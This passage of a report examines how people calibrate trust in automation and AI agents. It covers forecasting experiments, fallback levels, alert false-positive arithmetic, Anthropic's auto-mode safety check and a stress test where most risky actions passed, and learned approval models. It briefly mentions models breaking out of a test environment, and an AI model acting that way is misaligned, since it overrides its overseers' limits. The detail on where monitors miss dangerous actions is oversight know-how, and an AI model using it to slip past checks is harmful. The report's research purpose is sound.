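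| Case | Direction of movement | Who moved | Trigger | Did it reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pasteurisation plants | To manual | Operators | Pump faults, or growing skill at manual control | Trust partly recovered, but few operators handed over in a crisis |
| Simulated plants with six levels | Small steps around a middle level | Operators | None that stands out | Little to reverse |
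| Process plants | To manual, or to automation within very tight limits | Operators | Bad tuning, worn valves, sometimes distrust | Yes at some plants after repairs; mostly unknown |
| Patriot, 1991–2003 | To full delegation | US Army | Apparent success against Scud missiles | Yes, after the shootdowns |
| Patriot, from 2003 | Authority to fire withdrawn | US Air Force | Two friendly-fire shootdowns | Not by 2017 |
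| Reaper landings | From manual to automatic | US Air Force | Shortage of pilots, need for distant airfields | No |
| Driver assistance: control | Brief returns to manual | Drivers | Exits, traffic, a different driving style | Yes, usually soon |
| Driver assistance: attention | Towards full delegation | Drivers | Familiarity | Rarely, and sometimes only because the car locked the driver out |
| Medtronic 670G insulin pump | To manual | Users, and the pump itself | Blood tests, alarms, sensor trouble | Seldom on the same pump; use was higher on the redesigned one |
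| AI coding agents | Mainly to full delegation | Developers | Frequent prompts, growing experience | In part, for particular tasks or actions |
| OpenAI's internal agents | Work stopped | The company | Security incidents, and a model's growing capabilities | Yes, in stages and under tighter limits |

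## What keeps partial delegation stable

The accounting firm in the cost model stops supervising its agent when checking takes too long or catches too little, and it can get stuck in manual work because it no longer sees how the agent performs. Designers and managers can address both problems by making checks quicker and better, letting people take back part of a task instead of all of it, and continuing to collect evidence about a machine while people do its work. Good experiments support several of these remedies, but few of the experiments lasted more than one session.

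### Small corrections

People are more willing to use an imperfect machine if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could rely on a statistical model, but the researchers told them it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. More accurate forecasts earned more money.

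In the first experiment, only 32% of participants chose the model when they would have to accept all its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. Another experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied the size of the adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Participants who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
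| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Giving participants some control made a large difference, but giving them more had no detectable further effect. Participants who could move a forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by only 5 on average.

These people chose before they had seen the model make a mistake. In a further experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how far off they had been, and then chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% kept using the model in some way, usually combined with their own judgement. People who could adjust its forecasts in the first round were more likely to choose the model with no adjustments in the second (30%, against 12% of those who had to use its forecasts unchanged). So letting people correct the model can encourage full delegation as well as prevent a return to manual control.

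Limits on the corrections improved accuracy. In the second round, people who chose limited adjustments were off by 17.9 percentiles on average, compared with 20.3 for those who chose unlimited adjustments and 24.5 for those who relied on themselves. People picked their own method, but the researchers randomly assigned which version to offer them, and those offered the limited version also did better than those offered the unlimited one.

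*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) replicated the main finding with a different prediction task, and suggests that control may matter more to people than seeing how a model works. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* also replicated it, and found that letting people influence an algorithm's inputs had much less effect than letting them change its output.

It is less clear how far this applies to AI agents. People can adjust a forecast slightly because it is a number, but an action such as deleting a database is either done or not. The nearest equivalents are probably letting the user edit a plan or change a draft before it goes out. The forecasters also had no information that the model lacked, and Dietvorst and colleagues accept that tight limits on adjustment may do harm when people have better information. More worryingly, an adjustment of two percentiles hardly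 changes a forecast, so being allowed to make one must have mostly affected how people felt. That is useful when the model is better than they are, but the same comfort would lead to misuse of a bad model.

### Taking back one level, for a limited time

Users who distrust an agent with one kind of task should be able to restrict that task without taking back the rest. Suppose the accounting firm's agent reads invoices, matches them to orders and updates suppliers' bank details. The firm could let it read freely, match invoices under an automated check, and change bank details only with approval. If the agent then starts mismatching invoices in foreign currencies, the firm can require approval for those and leave the other settings unchanged. Somebody has to maintain these settings, though, and most users will probably keep no more than a handful of categories up to date. Those categories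 should reflect how much damage an action could do.

The same reasoning applies to the fallback, the setting a system moves to when it stops, fails or is overruled. In a staged fallback, a failure moves the agent down one level:

1. The agent acts, and an automated check blocks risky actions.
2. The agent acts on routine items and asks about the rest.
3. The agent writes a plan and waits for approval.
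4. The agent reads and suggests but changes nothing.
5. People do the work.

Claude Code's return to permission prompts after repeated blocks is a fallback of this kind. Medtronic's 670G pump, which could switch to manual control over a missed blood test, provides the best field evidence of the harm from a larger drop in autonomy. But the pump's redesign mostly removed reasons for leaving automatic mode, so its success doesn't show that an intermediate level would have helped.

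Lowering an agent's autonomy by one level is not enough after a serious failure that nobody understands. If the agent sends a client's tax records to a stranger, the firm should stop all of the agent's work until someone knows what else could go wrong, as OpenAI did after its models broke out of their test environment. The firm can then restore the agent's autonomy one level at a time.

A restriction also needs a review date. When the firm demotes the agent, it can name a person to review the decision in two weeks and state what would justify restoring the old level. The agent should not regain its authority automatically on that date, because it may still have the fault that led to the demotion. No experiment has tested this. The argument for it rests on cases like the control loops that one shift put in manual and nobody tried in automatic again.

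### Running the machine in parallel

A review is useful only if the firm has new evidence to consider. The firm can collect it by running the agent on the same invoices the accountants process, without acting on the agent's answers. Software engineers call this shadow mode. It lets the firm learn about the agent from each invoice while people do the work.

The amount of evidence the firm needs depends on what it wants to restore. In the cost model, supervised use is worthwhile if the agent fails on less than 12.5% of tasks. An agent that failed at exactly that rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 23 tasks without a mistake, so 23 clean tasks are decent evidence for resuming supervised use. Dropping the checks requires a failure rate below about 2.6%, which takes 114 clean tasks to establish with the same confidence. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in a thousand tasks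 would take about 3,000 clean tasks, so parallel running is a poor way to find rare dangers.

The accountants should finish each invoice before they see the agent's answer. An accountant who sees it first will tend to agree with it, and the comparison will then overstate the agent's accuracy. When Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a model's forecast first and let them change it freely, their final forecasts were 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 19 for people who didn't see it.

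Parallel running suits invoices because each one is separate. It suits a control loop less well, since a log of where the controller would have put the valve doesn't show how the process would have responded. An agent that works for hours has the same problem, because its second step depends on what its first step did. To run one in parallel, the firm would need a copy of its systems for the agent to act on. The case for parallel running follows directly from Denrell and March's work on learning, but direct tests with machines that people distrust are lacking.

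### Actions that people can undo

Making mistakes quicker to fix supports delegation more than almost any other change in the cost model. Suppose the firm holds every payment for a day, so that a mistake nobody caught at first takes 50 minutes to fix instead of 200. The agent can then work alone up to a failure rate of 12.5%, instead of 2.6%, and supervision beats manual work up to 33%. The firm can therefore keep partial delegation at higher failure rates, even if nobody trusts the agent more.

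Coding agents already work partly this way, which is why auto mode leaves edits to project files unchecked. According to Anthropic, auto mode's check also looks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it, and distinguishes sending code to a private store from sending it to a public one. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

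Bounds of this kind take work to maintain. Sandboxes, for example, isolate an agent from the rest of the computer. Anthropic describes them as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network breaks the isolation. People can also undo a mistake only if they notice it in time, and they can't undo some mistakes at all, such as leaking a password.

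### Telling people where to look

Lee and See's idea of specific trust suggests showing a machine's record for each kind of task. A display might show the accountants that the agent matched 412 of the last 420 domestic invoices correctly but only 31 of 40 foreign ones. This should help them decide what to delegate, but it won't necessarily make them check the agent's work.

In *Automation*, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these, although they could have caught the errors by checking gauges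 they knew to be accurate.

These students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. They still stopped looking as carefully, so a more accurate reliability figure wouldn't have solved the problem. Removing the aid wouldn't have helped either, because the students who had it responded correctly to more events overall (89 against 84).

Telling people how confident the machine is in each answer helps direct their attention to particular cases. The confidence has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. An agent can also ask a question when it is unsure, which gives the user a decision to make rather than just something to click. In the survey reported in *Hedwig*, 11 of 21 developers preferred to hear from an agent at key milestones, and two wanted to hear from it only when something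 risky or unexpected came up. Both signals fail when an agent confidently misunderstands the task, because it will report high confidence and ask nothing.

Software can also respond to how much a person trusts it. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people rated their trust in an AI adviser as they worked. When the rating was above 8 out of 10, a forced ten-second pause before the final decision reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When it was below 5, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking did little good.

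Constantly asking people to rate their trust in a system would be a nuisance at work. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) instead inferred trust from whether people followed a robot's advice and workload from how long they took to answer, then varied how much information the robot showed. They concluded that varying the information this way can improve the joint performance of human and robot. But their model treats trust and workload as separate and assumes that response time reflects only workload. A developer who approves a prompt in half a second may just have stopped reading, without trusting the system or having a light workload.

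### The arithmetic of alerts

When dangerous actions are rare, most alerts about an agent's actions can be false alarms, as with detectors of rare faults. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of dangerous actions but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the 5,094 alerts, or about 2%, would be for dangerous actions.

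If *q* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous actions the detector catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, the share of alerts that are real is *qd*/(*qd* + (1 − *q*)*f*). When one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the detector flags 5% of harmless ones, catching more of the dangerous actions hardly helps, since only about 2% of alerts are real even if it catches them all. Cutting *f* to 0.1% raises that share to about 50%.

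Checking fewer actions can have the same effect. Suppose all the dangerous actions are among the 2% that are hard to undo. A detector that checks only those 2,000 actions still catches 99 dangerous ones but raises 95 false alarms, so about half its alerts are real. The user sees 194 alerts instead of more than 5,000.

In Anthropic's two-stage check, flagging fewer ordinary actions meant missing more dangerous ones. In early tests, the quick first pass wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower second pass cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the second pass would raise the share of alerts that were correct from about 1% to 17%.

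Examining fewer actions is also risky if the danger isn't where the designers expected. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test of auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests, such as vague instructions to clean up old files. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 risky actions, or 81%. The published rates imply that 51 of the 142 never reached the second model, because they were of a kind that auto mode lets through without a check. The test shows that both the sorting of actions and the check itself can fail when instructions are vague. It is weak evidence of how often they fail in ordinary use, where requests are mostly clearer and few actions are risky, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check.

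### Learning from approvals and refusals

*Hedwig* describes a coding agent that tries to make its alerts selective by learning what each developer cares about. A separate formula, a logistic regression, gives each proposed action a score between zero and one based on 13 features, including the size of the change, how much of the project it could affect, whether it touches security, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. In the paper's demonstration, the agent silently carries out actions that score above 0.90. It also carries out those that score between 0.20 and 0.90, but lists them in a summary afterwards. If an action scores below 0.20, the agent has to stop and ask.

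Each decision the developer makes adjusts the formula. Five approvals of changes to a minor file make future prompts about that file less likely, while three refusals on a file that other programs depend on lead to more frequent prompts there. Some rules, such as a ban on changing the live system's settings, stay fixed no matter how many changes the developer approves. The developer can also withdraw trust from one area without resetting the rest, which is the one-level, one-task fallback in practice.

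The test was very small and involved no developers. The researchers invented 20 past decisions for a cautious developer and 20 for a permissive one, and trained the formula on each set. Hedwig then did two short programming tasks, which required 11 file changes. A language model judged which changes deserved a check-in. For comparison, Claude Code did the same tasks with the developer's preferences in a written instruction file.

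| Invented developer | Check-ins the judge wanted | Hedwig | Claude Code with written instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both among the 4 |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig caught everything the cautious developer would have wanted to see, while Claude Code missed half of it. But Hedwig also interrupted the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. Each condition was run only once, so the difference between Hedwig's six check-ins with the cautious developer and four with the permissive one could easily be noise. The comparison also leaves out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts.

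A bigger problem is that approvals may be careless. Hedwig treats an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins. A typical Claude Code user would qualify, and so would many who have stopped reading what they approve. Hedwig would then ask them less often, giving them fewer chances to correct it. It has some protection against this because it also records how carefully developers review changes and keeps asking about certain structural changes whatever the developer's history. Those continued questions account for the permissive developer's four unwanted interruptions and make them look more reasonable.

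Learning only from the approvals of attentive developers would be safer. A company could test developers with planted errors and count a developer's approvals as evidence only while that developer keeps catching the errors.

### Rewards for careful checking

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why even a fully informed person may accept an AI's answer too readily. Working out an answer takes effort, and accepting one doesn't. A person who only wants to maximise their own payoff will accept the AI's answer when

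*a* ≥ *h* − *c*/(*g* + *b*)

- *a* is the chance that the AI is right.
- *h* is the chance that the person would be right.
- *c* is the cost of the effort.
- *g* is the gain from a right answer, and *b* is the loss from a wrong one.

Suppose a right answer earns 6 pence, a wrong one loses 4 pence, and the effort of working out an answer by hand is worth 1 penny. Someone who would be right 85% of the time by hand will then accept any delegated answer that is at least 75% likely to be right. If the gains and losses are ten times larger and the effort stays the same, the threshold rises to 84%. Higher stakes have this effect only if the person checking the answers bears them.

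Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to think. In their experiment, 180 people identified 30 distorted images within five minutes, with suggestions from an AI and an indication of its confidence. Everyone could earn at most £1.80, but in different ways:

| Payment | Result |
|---|---|
| 6 pence for each right answer | The baseline |
| 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 pence if the person worked it out alone | People chased the bonus at the expense of accuracy |
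| 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 pence for working it out alone when the AI's confidence was low | Less over-reliance and better joint performance |

Paying developers for every prompt they refuse would probably have the same result as the flat bonus, because they would refuse harmless actions to collect the money. Scoring them on how many planted errors they catch, with a penalty for needless refusals, would be harder to game. The targeted bonus also depends on knowing where people are likely to outperform the machine, which is easier to judge for images than for an agent's unfamiliar work.

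Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights with misleading automation. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of group, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the results. Conscientious pilots may simply feel more accountable and also check more.

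It also matters who may change the level of autonomy. Companies that use Claude Code can set a default for all their staff or turn auto mode off. It is sensible to let whoever is doing the work reduce an agent's autonomy at any time, and to require agreement from whoever would bear the loss before anyone raises it above a set limit. But an authority that can impose a restriction should also have to review it, because otherwise it may have as little reason to reconsider as the US Air Force had with Patriot.

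### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for these decisions based on what the user does. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a designer can require even a very capable agent to consult its user at every step.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
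| Operator | Helps on request | Direct all the work |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Edit the plan, or take over at any time |
| Consultant | Leads, and asks for advice and preferences | Comment, pause the agent and ask for changes |
| Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or refuse |
| Observer | Does everything | Watch, and use an emergency off-switch |

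A user who approves a plan is a collaborator if they can edit it directly and a consultant if they can't. A user who reviews high-stakes actions is an approver. Automated checks have no obvious place on the scale, because it describes the user's involvement, not the quality of supervision. A developer in auto mode is close to an observer but can still interrupt, until repeated blocks bring back the prompts.

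Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and surroundings. A significant change to any of these would require a new certificate. They also suggest choosing the level by testing the agent without help, then gradually adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five roles and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

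A certificate may record the role the user is supposed to play rather than the one they actually play. An approver who clicks without reading is an observer in practice, and Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. Their test also measures success on typical tasks, so an agent could pass it and still do something disastrous once in a few thousand attempts.

### Should people approve more?

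The argument for more human approval is that people have information that isn't available to an automated check. A developer knows whether "clean up the old files" was meant to include last year's backups, and auto mode did worst on ambiguous requests like this in the stress test. A careful reviewer may also do better than the check, as Anthropic accepts for high-stakes systems.

The argument against relying on approval prompts is that most reviewers don't stay careful for long. The testers in Anthropic's study refused few of the dangerous commands, and fewer still once they had seen 50 prompts. More prompts can also reduce supervision overall. Gusto's engineers were so tired of prompts that some were turning off the checks entirely, and the company adopted auto mode to stop this.

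These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because attention is limited and each prompt uses some of it. A developer with 20 minutes a day for supervision can give three seconds each to 400 prompts or five minutes each to four decisions. The second is almost certainly better, provided the four are well chosen. Plans are good candidates, since users do object to them, and so are irreversible actions. An automated check can handle the rest, and restricting what the agent can access limits the harm from anything the check misses.

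### Rules for deploying agents

The evidence for these measures varies a lot, and much of it comes from people forecasting test scores or from companies judging their own products.

| Rule | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Let people edit plans and drafts without stopping the agent | Repeated experiments with forecasts; some support from owners of cars with shared steering |
| Ask people about plans and irreversible actions, and leave routine actions to an automated check | Field data and a large test, both from Anthropic; the arithmetic of alerts |
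| Set levels by type of action | Field evidence that drivers and developers already keep some tasks for themselves, but no comparison of results |
| After a minor failure, fall back one level; after a serious and unexplained one, stop | Insulin pumps and OpenAI's pauses, both indirectly; otherwise argument |
| Make actions reversible and limit what the agent can reach | Common practice in software; the cost model |
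| Reward reviewers for catching planted errors, and penalise needless refusals | One experiment with images, by analogy |
| Give every restriction a review date and someone responsible for it | Argument, from cases where nobody looked again |
| Run a demoted agent in parallel | Argument, from research on learning |
| Let the agent learn when to ask | A test with invented developers |

Weak evidence matters less when a measure takes little effort and is easy to reverse. A company has little reason to wait for a trial before setting a review date, for example. Letting an agent learn to ask less often calls for more caution because its mistakes would be hard to see. The company would do better to keep people answering every prompt at first and record which ones the agent would have skipped.
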